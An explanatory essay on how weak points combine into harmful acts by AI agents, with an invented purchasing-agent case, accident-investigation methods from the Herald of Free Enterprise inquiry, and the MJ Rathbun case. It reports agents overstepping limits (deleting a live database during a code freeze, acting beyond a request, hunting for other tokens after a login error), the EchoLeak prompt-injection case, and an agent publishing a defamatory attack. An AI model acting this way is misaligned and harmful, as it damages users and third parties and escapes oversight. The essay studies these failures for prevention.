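# Failure chains in AI agent deployments: how several weak points combine into a single apparently unauthorised act

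## How several weak points can produce one unauthorised act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, sort mail and pay invoices. In 2025 and 2026, some of these agents deleted live databases, published attacks on people or entered other companies' systems without being asked. Attention usually goes to the triggering act, which is the last action before the harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, note that public reports of such events describe the outcome but rarely the mechanism, so readers cannot tell whether the cause was a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task. Often there were several causes. A failure chain is the set of earlier conditions and decisions that together made a harmful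 act possible, in the order they arose.

Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues examined, 62 had no attacker. In those incidents, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found a lower share in *The Agent Incident Registry*, where 87 of 184 records of actual harm had no attacker. However, their catalogue is broader and includes attacks on AI systems and cases where a person acted on bad output. Both collections include only disclosed incidents.

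### What an agent consists of

The model only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, the software around the model that turns its text into an action and feeds the outcome back to it as more text. The agent plans, acts, observes and plans again until the task is done.

Instructions also reach the model as text. The charter is a standing instruction that states what the agent is for and what it may do, whether in a system prompt (text that the operator places before every task), a file or a job description. Other instructions come with the current request. Emails, web pages and error messages arrive through the tools and join the same text as the instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the model as a mediator between human intent, the operator's policy, tools and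 credentials, and notes that planning steps, retrieved documents and other agents may come between the original request and the final action.

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. It limits an agent differently from a charter, which the model has to interpret and may interpret badly. A bank's server checks the token without consulting the charter. This is why *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that role prompts can steer behaviour but do not by themselves create enforceable limits. An agent may be able to send a valid order to a stockbroker without having permission to place one.

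Agents often have credentials that give them more access than their task requires. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), coding agents in practice inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as server keys, tokens for code-hosting sites and cloud account profiles. An agent may need only one of the credentials the developer needed, and only for a few hours.

### Three meanings of "unauthorised"

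People call an act unauthorised when it breaks an explicit instruction, when it goes beyond what the person in charge intended, or when it exceeds what the system technically permits. An act often meets one of these criteria but not the others.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of Emily, who asks her agent which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it also archives and deletes some of the messages. Emily had not forbidden this and the mailbox allowed it, but she had asked only for suggestions. No important mail was lost, yet Zhang and colleagues still count this as overstepping because they judge the act against the task Emily delegated, regardless of the damage. In their sandbox, which deliberately leaves the unauthorised action technically possible, agents overstepped in 19.2%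 of 6,864 runs. They built every task around some pressure to overstep, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary use.

In July 2025, the coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze. Its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing, but its credentials allowed the deletion.

An agent can also follow an instruction and still do something its owner never authorised. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates. An insider outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. It does both, because its permissions are the same no matter who asks. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues more generally that a system's permissions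 can formally authorise an action that violates the organisation's actual intent.

Technical permission is tied to a credential, regardless of who holds it or what they use it for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's log of agent misbehaviour in which an agent met a login error partway through a task and then searched configuration files for other tokens. The system had refused the first credential but might well have accepted another.

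*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) distinguishes whether an action would follow the rules from whether it would do what the user actually wanted. Only the first question has a definite answer. A program can check whether a payment is within budget, both before and after it is made, but it cannot check intent in the same way, because intent has no formal definition and the evidence is in someone's head. Feedback afterwards is a poor substitute, since people tend to forgive an overstep that turned out well. The paper also describes the opposite mismatch, in which the security controls work but the user loses out. An agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, the letting agency's agent then demands far too much personal data, and a security monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit.

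Most incidents that make the news are only apparently unauthorised. Nobody asked for the action, or it broke an instruction, but the agent's access allowed it or failed to prevent it.

### An invented example: the purchasing agent

In this invented case, a manufacturer sets up a purchasing agent with a one-line charter to keep suppliers happy. When an invoice is nearly due, the agent drafts a reminder to the accounts department, and a clerk reads the draft before sending it.

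The charter is vague. It names an outcome but sets no spending limit, no stopping point and no other limit on the means. Zhang and colleagues list this among the pressures that lead agents to overstep. It does no harm yet, because the worst thing the agent can produce is a bad draft. It is a latent condition, a weakness that goes unnoticed until some act makes it matter. In a real case from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up "old branches", meaning side versions of a program. The user may have meant only the copies on one machine, but because the agent could reach the shared server, the ambiguous request led it to delete the branches there.

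Then the clerk gets busy, and the agent starts sending the reminders itself. Later it fills in payment forms, and by the summer it schedules payments, which the clerk releases in a batch every Friday. This is scope creep, in which a task grows in steps that nobody assesses as a whole. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a closely related problem, "autonomy creep", in which the delegated scope expands through defaults, remembered permissions or fewer prompts. (The Australian Signals Directorate applies "scope creep" to over-broad permissions, which are a separate problem here.) Nobody has changed the charter, but its three words now apply to payments. The agent, which could previously please a supplier by writing polite reminders, can now do so by paying early.

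Some scheduled payments fail for lack of funds, so an administrator connects the agent to the bank to let it read balances. The bank's standard token also permits transfers. Until now, the clerk's Friday release has been a barrier, meaning something that is supposed to stop a chain, but the agent can now bypass it. The clerk goes on releasing the Friday batch and sees nothing different. This is hard to prevent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to restrict an agent to the rights it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and whether the rules can change as the agent gains tools. They leave both questions open. A similar problem arises with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *AI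 Identity* (2026) explains that an agent that has logged in to a server that uses this protocol implicitly gains access to every tool on it.

At the end of the month sixty invoices are overdue. The agent starts a sub-agent, a second agent that takes on part of the work, and gives it the whole token with a paraphrased instruction: settle overdue balances today so that suppliers stay satisfied. The part about suppliers is the first agent's guess at what would please them. This handover is amplified delegation, which means passing on authority that lets the receiver do more than the task needs or the giver meant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) states that each handover should instead shrink authority. The paraphrase also omits three facts: the token was for reading balances, payments wait until Friday, and the firm is disputing one of the invoices. The sub-agent has no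 reason to suspect any of this because, as Anthropic explains about its own system, the parent agent's instruction sits where the user's message would be, so the task looks fully authorised.

The accounts department has withheld payment on a disputed €240,000 invoice because half the goods arrived broken. The sub-agent transfers the full sum. The bank requires no second approval for a request with a valid token, so the transfer goes through without review. The money arrives within seconds, and the firm can get it back only if the supplier agrees. This makes the transfer an irreversible step, an action whose effects nobody can undo, or not in time to prevent the harm. Bhatia and Neuman would make reversibility the main measure of risk because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied.

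Such steps are a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls. About 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. A model classified each call in isolation, a method that would miss most of what happened in the purchasing agent's case, because reading a balance or starting a sub-agent is harmless on its own.

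The €240,000 transfer was unauthorised only in the sense that the firm never intended it. It broke no explicit instruction and exceeded no technical permission. The five weak points were not equally important. Investigators often apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would still have happened without a given condition. A read-only token or a second approval at the bank would have prevented the transfer. A precise charter or a fuller handover would have made it less likely, but a model would still have had to read the text correctly. If the task had never grown, the administrator would have had no reason to connect the bank.

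An attacker could also have exploited the same weaknesses. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access for convenience and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool can then approve payments in the agent's name.

### How often the weak points coincide

All the numbers in this calculation are assumptions. Public records cannot replace them with measured ones, because, as Kumar and colleagues warn, a registry of disclosed events contains no count of the deployments behind them. Suppose each of the five weak points exists in 10% of deployments. If they arise independently, the share of deployments with all five is

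0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

A manager could reasonably ignore that. But independence is a bad assumption here. The team that writes a one-line charter because of a deadline is also the team that takes the standard token and skips the review. So suppose that 2% of deployments are rushed and that each weak point exists in 60% of those. To keep the overall rate at 10%, each must exist in about 9% of the rest. Within each group, let the weak points still arise independently. The share with all five is now

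0.02 × 0.6⁵ + 0.98 × 0.09⁵ ≈ 0.00156, or about 1 in 640.

That is roughly 156 times as many, and more than 99% of the coincidences fall in the rushed deployments. An auditor who counted each weak point separately would miss the difference, because they would find the same 10% in both cases. Even this probably understates the link, since one weak point can cause the next. For example, the purchasing agent needed access to the bank only because it had begun to schedule payments.

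Reid and colleagues define a risk factor as a condition that makes a failure more likely, and an organisation can deploy successfully despite having one. Even with all five weak points present, something must still go wrong during a run, such as a wrong guess about what an instruction means. Suppose that the weak points remain, so that any wrong guess causes harm, and that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of one. Over 2,000 runs, or about a year at eight runs per working day, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. In a trial of 100 runs it is only about 10%, so the firm would most likely see nothing wrong and conclude that the arrangement was safe.

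This last calculation treats the runs as independent, and they may not be. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times under each of 24 combinations of model, settings and software. In 24.3% of the cases, the agent overstepped at least once in the three runs. If each run had independently had a 19.2% chance of overstepping, the benchmark's overall rate, the figure would have been about 47%. It was lower probably because the same agent tends to repeat its behaviour on the same task, right or wrong. The 86% therefore applies to a firm whose own agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error on every run. If 1 in 1,000 were only the average across many firms, fewer would suffer any harm, but those that did would suffer it repeatedly. Those firms may also have bought the same product. Reid and colleagues point out that many copies of an agent can run from a single specification, and every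 copy has the same flaw.

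## How investigators reconstruct a failure chain

The purchasing agent's chain was easy to follow because the example included every fact. A real investigator starts from the harm and works backwards through records that may be incomplete. Transport investigators have done this for decades. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts aviation's methods for classifying human error. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring agents, calls aviation the gold standard because its investigators almost always study the organisation's decisions as well as the technical fault.

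Investigators usually secure the records, build a timeline, list the barriers that should have stopped the act, ask whether the act would still have happened without each condition, ask why each condition existed, and decide how far back to trace the causes. All six steps appear in the British inquiry into the loss of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which traced the failure from a sleeping crewman to the company's management.

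### From the open doors to the managers ashore

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the Herald left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with her bow doors open. Vehicles board through these doors, and the sea poured through them onto the vehicle deck. The ship capsized about four minutes after passing the outer harbour wall. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives 193 deaths, five more than the inquiry had confirmed by its report in September 1987. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin.

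Investigators collect evidence first because it disappears quickly. The Herald inquiry had the wreck, the survivors' testimony and the company's internal memos. For an agent, the main evidence is the activity log, which records everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it. According to Ezell and colleagues, in the spring of 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. A company that notices the damage after six weeks may therefore have no log to read. Other evidence is outside the company's control. Trout and colleagues point out that text on someone else's web page may have diverted the agent, and that the page may since have changed or disappeared.

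Investigators should build the timeline from system records wherever possible, because people misremember. The Herald's first officer had to stay on the vehicle deck to make sure the doors were closed. He testified that he thought he had seen the assistant boatswain coming. He had been badly injured in the disaster, and the court concluded that his account was inaccurate. It believed he had left with the doors open, expecting the assistant boatswain to arrive. An agent's log avoids this problem because it contains the exact text the model received, though the agent's later explanation of its act is much less reliable. Investigators still have to match the agent's log against the logs of the systems it used, since a record of what the agent requested does not prove what the server did.

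A timeline also has to begin well before the accident. An agent's timeline may need to start on the day someone issued the credential or last changed the charter. The Herald's had to go back at least to October 1983, when the assistant boatswain of its sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, fell asleep and the ship sailed from Dover with its bow doors open.

Investigators next list the barriers and record whether each one was missing, failed, or was bypassed. On the Herald, the assistant boatswain should have closed the doors and the first officer should have waited to see it done. The captain should have known the state of the doors before he sailed. But he could not see them from the bridge, he had no indicator light, and the company's standing orders told him to assume that the ship was ready unless someone reported a problem. He would therefore hear nothing whether the doors were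 shut or nobody had checked them. Many other ships have watertight walls dividing the hull as a further barrier, but a ferry of this type has an open vehicle deck from end to end. The boatswain, who was probably the last man on that deck, could have shut the doors himself, but he told the court that it was not his duty.

Investigators then apply the but-for test to each condition. The Herald would not have flooded if the doors had been shut, and the captain would almost certainly have stopped if the bridge had had an indicator light. However, the Pride had sailed with open doors in 1983 and stayed upright, so the doors alone could not explain the capsize. Investigators found the other conditions through tests after the accident. The crew had filled the ballast tanks in the bow so that the ship would fit the ramp at Zeebrugge, and she sailed with her bow still low. A ship under way also sits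 deeper in shallow water, and at about 18 knots the bow wave was high enough to engulf the doors. At a lower speed and in deeper water, people on the vehicle deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them.

The result of the but-for test depends on which change the investigator imagines. Having the assistant boatswain awake would have changed one evening, whereas requiring a report to the captain that the doors were shut would have changed every voyage. The test also fails when either of two conditions would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose an agent deletes a database with one token while a second, equally powerful token lies in the same folder. Without the first token, the agent might have used the second, much as the agent in Anthropic's log looked for other tokens after its login error. If so, removing either token alone would not have prevented the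 deletion, and the test would count neither as a cause.

Legal theorists avoid this result with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition passes if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the harm. The token that the agent used passes. The investigator should still report the unused token, even though it fails the test, because revoking only the used one would have achieved little.

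A language model may act differently when it receives the same text twice, so removing a weak point usually changes how likely the agent is to take the same action. Investigators can estimate that change only by rerunning the incident.

The fifth step is to ask why each condition existed. The first officer left the deck because he was under pressure to get to his station on the bridge. In August 1986, the operations manager at Zeebrugge had told staff to press first officers who were too slow and to get ships away 15 minutes early. The bridge had no indicator light because managers had dismissed requests for one, thinking it frivolous to spend money on equipment that showed whether employees had done their jobs. The company fitted the lights to its other ships within days of the disaster. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, concluded that the underlying faults lay higher up in the company,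 and found a "disease of sloppiness" at every level.

He could have gone further. The managers wanted early departures because the Channel crossing was a competitive business, and that too had causes. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents, observed that investigators tend to stop at a familiar explanation for which they already know a remedy. As a result, they find the causes they already expected. A more defensible rule is to stop when no reader of the report could change the next cause, and to state who those readers are. A regulator, the model's supplier and a company that uses the agent would then stop at different places for the same incident.

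Criminal courts have a different stopping rule, because they need a defendant. Prosecutors charged seven people and the ferry's operating company with manslaughter. The judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, because the law required negligence by a single "controlling mind" and the failures were spread across several people. The inquiry, which did not need to find such a person, led to the creation in 1989 of the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which investigates only to establish causes and prevent a repeat.

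### Latent conditions, fault trees and drift

The most widely used account of what investigators should look for comes from the British psychologist James Reason, in his 1990 book Human Error and later work. He separated active failures, which people at the controls commit just before an accident, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create long before. In his "Swiss cheese" model, each barrier is a slice of cheese with holes in it. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when they briefly line up. An investigator using this model would focus less on the person at the controls and would count the missing indicator light as a hole that had been open for years.

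Reason's Swiss cheese model is less helpful for explaining why the holes line up, or how large a hole has to be before it counts. Aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which builds on Reason's work, makes the search for causes more systematic. Ezell and colleagues describe its four levels of causes: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences.

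Fault trees are more exact about combinations. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. An analyst puts the harm at the top and asks what would be enough to produce it, joining conditions with "and" where all are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough. A simplified tree for the Herald could use these conditions:

- P: the person responsible does not close the doors
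- J: the doors jam
- O: the first officer leaves without checking them
- R: nobody has to report that they are shut
- N: the bridge has no indicator light
- W: the bow wave reaches the open doorway
- U: the vehicle deck has no dividing walls

The capsize is then

T = (P or J) and O and R and N and W and U.

The doors did not jam in 1987, but a fault tree includes whatever could have happened. Multiplying out the bracket gives

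T = (P and O and R and N and W and U) or (J and O and R and N and W and U).

Each bracket is a minimal cut set, a group of conditions that is sufficient for the harm but would not be if any one of them were removed. Disciplining the assistant boatswain affects only P, and the ship could still be lost through J. Requiring a report that the doors are shut removes R, which is in both sets, so on this tree it would prevent every capsize of this kind. Minimal cut sets also solve the problem of the two tokens. Each token appears in its own set, which shows that the company has to revoke both.

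A very small cut set is a warning that few things have to go wrong to cause the failure. For example, if an agent's token lets it delete the only copy of some data, one wrong command is a minimal cut set by itself.

Engineers usually estimate the probability of a cut set by multiplying the probabilities of its members. The result is too low when one pressure makes several members more likely at once, as in a rushed deployment or on the Herald, whose crew had to leave early. A fault tree does not easily represent such a pressure. It also requires the analyst to list the possible failures in advance. This is feasible for a pump, which can leak, jam or stop, but a language model can produce any command its tools accept, so "the agent chooses a harmful action" tends to become a single box whose probability nobody knows.

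Rasmussen's own theory, published in 1997, is about that pressure. He described work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or accidents happen. Managers push work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pushes can move work towards the accident boundary without any single step being reckless, and that boundary is hard to see until someone crosses it. Rasmussen used the Herald as an example, since the people who designed the ship, planned its loading and set its timetable each made decisions without a view of the whole.

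Drift is the only one of these three accounts that explains how several barriers can weaken over the same period without anyone deciding to weaken them. It fits scope creep well. Each permission a team gives an agent saves some work, and each week without an accident makes the next permission seem safer. But investigators can fit the theory to almost any accident afterwards, so an investigator who suspects drift needs dated evidence of the steps, such as permission changes, falling review times or a growing share of actions that nobody checked.

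### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved further away from explaining accidents as a sequence of events. In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety means keeping a system within certain limits, and an accident happens when the controls fail to do so. Each control has a controller, which may be a person, a program or a company, that acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller decides what to do based on its process model, or its beliefs about the state of the process and how it works.

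The captain was the controller on the bridge of the Herald. In his process model, the doors were closed. He received no feedback about them, and the standing orders led him to take that as a sign that all was well. Leveson's method for past accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), applies the same analysis to everyone with some control over the outcome, up to the managers and the regulator. The investigator gathers the basic facts, draws the control structure, asks why each controller's behaviour seemed reasonable at the time, looks for flaws in the structure as a whole and recommends changes.

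This method can explain accidents in which no component failed. In the purchasing agent's case, for instance, investigators would find few faulty components, but by looking for missing controls they would learn that nobody who could stop the transfer knew about it.

The same theory has a version for use before an accident, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied it to systems that contain AI. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, then looks for unsafe control actions, and finally works out how each could come about. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

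- it is absent when the system needs it
- it happens when it should not
- it comes at the wrong time
- it lasts for the wrong length of time

Barrett and colleagues expect the last two to be especially hard to deal with, because an AI system may act much faster than the person supervising it.

They then listed how AI could cause each part of the control loop to fail. Some of their scenarios concern advanced systems that deceive their developers or reject a stop command. Others could happen at an ordinary company. A supervisor may overestimate a model and give it work beyond its ability. A company may refuse to switch a system off because its business depends on it. Managers may relax a safety rule after a period without accidents that was only luck. Barrett and colleagues adopt Leveson's point that controls often decay in this way until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. She considers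 it a mistake to repair only what that event exposed. They recommend regular audits, and formal checks whenever a system changes, since these can reveal the decay before anything goes wrong.

There is still little evidence that this works for AI. Barrett and colleagues tried their list of causes on a hypothetical agent that searches chat messages for bomb threats for an intelligence agency, and reported that many of them applied. They also cite a June 2025 study by Simon Mylius, who used STPA on a scenario in which a coding agent inserts hidden weaknesses into software and found causes that less structured methods can miss. Neither exercise involved a real accident, and Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with one built on another method. Their detailed analysis covers only human controllers supervising a system in operation. It leaves out groups of agents and most of the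 management and regulation above the supervisor, where the Herald inquiry found the deepest faults.

### Sorting the causes of an agent's act

None of these methods was made for language models. An investigator who asks why an agent deleted something needs to know what kinds of causes are possible. Ezell and colleagues divide these causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

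System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding (or harness). In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made it excessively flattering. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial alone, but it suspected that together they had caused the flattery. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

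Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent. The task may be vague, conflict with another instruction, or come with too little time or money. The tools may be unavailable, faulty or insecure, may fail without reporting the error to the agent, or may give it more access than the task needs. The information may be missing, poor or hostile, as when a web page contains hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that normally bases its advice on a customer's past orders. When a usage limit blocks its requests to the order system, the agent gives generic advice instead.

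Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four types with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website:

- Observation: it overlooks an existing part of the code and plans a duplicate.
- Understanding: it does not grasp what a subscription involves, so it writes nothing to bill customers again each month.
- Decision-making: it builds its own form for card details although the payment company offers a safer one.
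- Action execution: it leaves out the code that should handle errors.

These labels describe behaviour and don't imply that a model thinks as a person does. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the system and its context. If hidden text on a web page leads an agent to send private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor and the lack of a filter is a system factor. Both findings are useful because the developer can add a filter and the customer can block the page. Some factors fit two categories. For example, a badly specified reward in training is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever category points to a remedy.

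To test these explanations, investigators need three kinds of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. Ezell and colleagues explain which records help investigate which causes.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs and code | Yes | No | No |
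| User prompts, outside text such as web pages, and all information about tools | No | Yes | No |
| The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact version and settings, and access to the model (mainly for reruns) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single record in the table is enough to identify a cognitive error. An investigator has to infer one by comparing what the model received with what it did, which requires records of both.

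In 2025, researchers found a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public information was enough to identify the email as a contextual factor and a missing filter as a system factor, but not to determine whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of outside text might fix the first problem but not the second. Ezell and colleagues conclude that only the detailed logs, the model's reasoning and the records of Microsoft's defences could show which problem occurred and whether the repair was adequate.

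One proposal is that published incident reports should by default contain the exact version of the model and system, settings that are not sensitive, links to public documentation, a redacted log, and a description of each tool and what it allowed the agent to do. Developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep the rest for investigators who ask, including complete inputs and outputs, a history of changes, how the agent obtained access to each tool, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. In serious cases, investigators may also need secure access to the same version of the model.

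The framework leaves out the kind of causes that the Herald inquiry found most important. It includes "more access than the task needs" as a contextual factor, but has no category for the manager who approved the access or the deadline that led to it. Trout and colleagues adopt the three categories and add organisational decisions, which they consider as important as the technical analysis. They would ask whether the company used the agent for something it was not designed to do, whether anyone ignored warnings from testing, whether human oversight was working, and whether staff had come to rely on the system too much. They think examining the model's internal workings is unlikely to be practical in the near term, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are and developers restrict access to their models.

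### What incident reports must contain

Whether investigators get these records depends partly on the law. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still in its third draft. It called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis but did not explain how to do the analysis or what information to use. The final code, published in July 2025, keeps both requirements. It implements the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents. These are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights.

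Companies that sign the code undertake to report, as far as they know:

- the dates of the incident, the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events that led to it, directly or indirectly
- the model involved and the evidence of its involvement
- the company's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do
- a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone circumvented
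- related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses

The first report is due between 2 and 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the type of harm. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Companies must keep the documentation for at least five years. The raw logs may still be missing, since a company may have deleted them before it heard of the incident.

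California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. A developer of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident was connected with the developer's internal use of a model. The report need not include a chain of events or a root cause. The law also covers only extreme cases, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

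Most incidents with agents fall outside both regimes. If an agent deletes a small company's database, neither regime requires the company that deployed the agent to explain how it happened, and that company may have a reason to keep quiet. Trout and colleagues report that in cyber insurance, some companies and insurers suppress the findings of an investigation to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They suggest that insurers should require a structured report on the causes before settling a large claim. Several of them work for insurers and stand to gain from a market for such policies, but their proposal would extend reporting to companies not covered by the law.

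### Hindsight, root causes and straight lines

A reconstruction can be accurate in every detail and still mislead, because investigators already know the outcome when they write it. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them an outcome. Those volunteers judged that outcome more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Knowing the outcome also affects blame. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases, changing only the severity of the patient's injury. When the injury was permanent instead of temporary, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

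An investigator who reads an agent's log after a disaster will notice the one line that looks like a warning, and may overlook the many harmless runs with a similar line. Fischhoff's result suggests that resolving to be fair is not enough, and that it is better to hide the outcome. An investigator can cut the log off just before the triggering act, mix it with logs from harmless runs, and ask a colleague which of them look dangerous. Comparison with harmless cases also helps in assessing latent conditions, since many companies have vague charters and excessive permissions without suffering any harm. The inquiry learned from the Pride's 1983 voyage that open doors had not been enough to sink a ship of the same design, so it looked at speed, depth and trim.

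Another objection is that the choice of a "root cause" is arbitrary. Leveson argues that people tend to choose it for reasons unrelated to the accident, such as which cause is cheapest to fix or whom they want to blame. The Herald inquiry identified the assistant boatswain's failure to close the doors as an immediate cause, criticised the first officer's absence more severely, and traced the underlying faults to the company. All three findings were true, and the but-for test does not rank them, because the doors would have been shut if any of the three had been different.

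Instead of searching for a single root cause, investigators can list every condition that passed the test and rank the conditions for a stated purpose. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat would choose the condition that appears in the most cut sets and is easiest to change, which for the Herald was probably the missing indicator light. A court assigning responsibility would ask who knew of the danger and had the power to act. These rankings can differ without either being wrong, but they become arbitrary when the author does not state the purpose. This is a risk under the European code, which requires a root cause analysis without defining a root cause.

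The most basic criticism of the chain is that it suggests events follow one another in a line, while many accidents involve loops. For example, when no accidents happen, people relax the controls, which makes an accident more likely. Barrett and colleagues add that a cause and the hazard it creates can arise at the same time. They therefore cite newer guidance for STPA that works back from the hazard, so that the analyst does not assume a sequence.

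Part of this criticism does not apply to a list of conditions in the order they arose, because such a list does not imply that each condition caused the next. The purchasing agent's one-line charter, for example, did not cause the bank to issue a standard token. For a single run that ended in an irreversible step, such a list and a but-for test may be all a company needs. A full CAST analysis takes trained people and much more time, and it can produce dozens of findings without showing which matters most.

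But a list that covers only one run will miss earlier information that never reached the people who needed it. The ferry company's ships had gone to sea with open doors at least five times before the disaster. Managers knew about some of these voyages and had not told the other captains. A chain that began on the evening of 6 March would show that the captain didn't know his own doors were open, but it would leave out that he didn't know about the earlier voyages. If he had known about them, he might have asked whether his doors were closed.

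## An open-ended brief: the agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Shambaugh had closed a code change the agent had proposed. He had no access to the agent's logs, so he reconstructed the case from its public activity on GitHub. The agent's operator later anonymously released a statement and a copy of the file that defined the agent's personality. These sources show the agent's brief in unusual detail, but they do not settle whether a person ordered the attack.

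### From set-up to shutdown

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers and connect to language models of their choice. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a timeline from 13 February, dates the agent's GitHub account to 31 January and its blog to 8 February.

On Tuesday 10 February, the agent proposed replacing some of Matplotlib's calls to one function with a faster equivalent. Its opening comment, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cites benchmarks in which the new version took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63. Both the idea and the benchmarks came from Shambaugh, who had written them up as a "good first issue", an easy task that helps new programmers learn how the project works. Writing it up had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. Matplotlib required every new contribution to involve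 a human who understood the code. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case, describes closing the agent's request as routine.

According to Longterm Wiki's timeline, the agent published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" about 30 to 40 minutes later and linked to it in the discussion of its code. The agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. It attributed his decision to fear of competition, writing "It's insecurity, plain and simple." A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". The agent apologised on 11 February but kept proposing code to other projects.

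Shambaugh replied on his own blog the next day. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally from people who had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to withdraw its article because an AI tool had made up quotations attributed to him. About six days after the attack, the operator came forward and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its activity on GitHub stopped.

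### The brief and the personality file

In a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length, the operator says the agent's main job was to be an "autonomous scientific coder" that would find bugs in science-related open-source projects, fix them and propose the changes. The operator mentions no list of projects and no instruction for what to do when a project refused a contribution.

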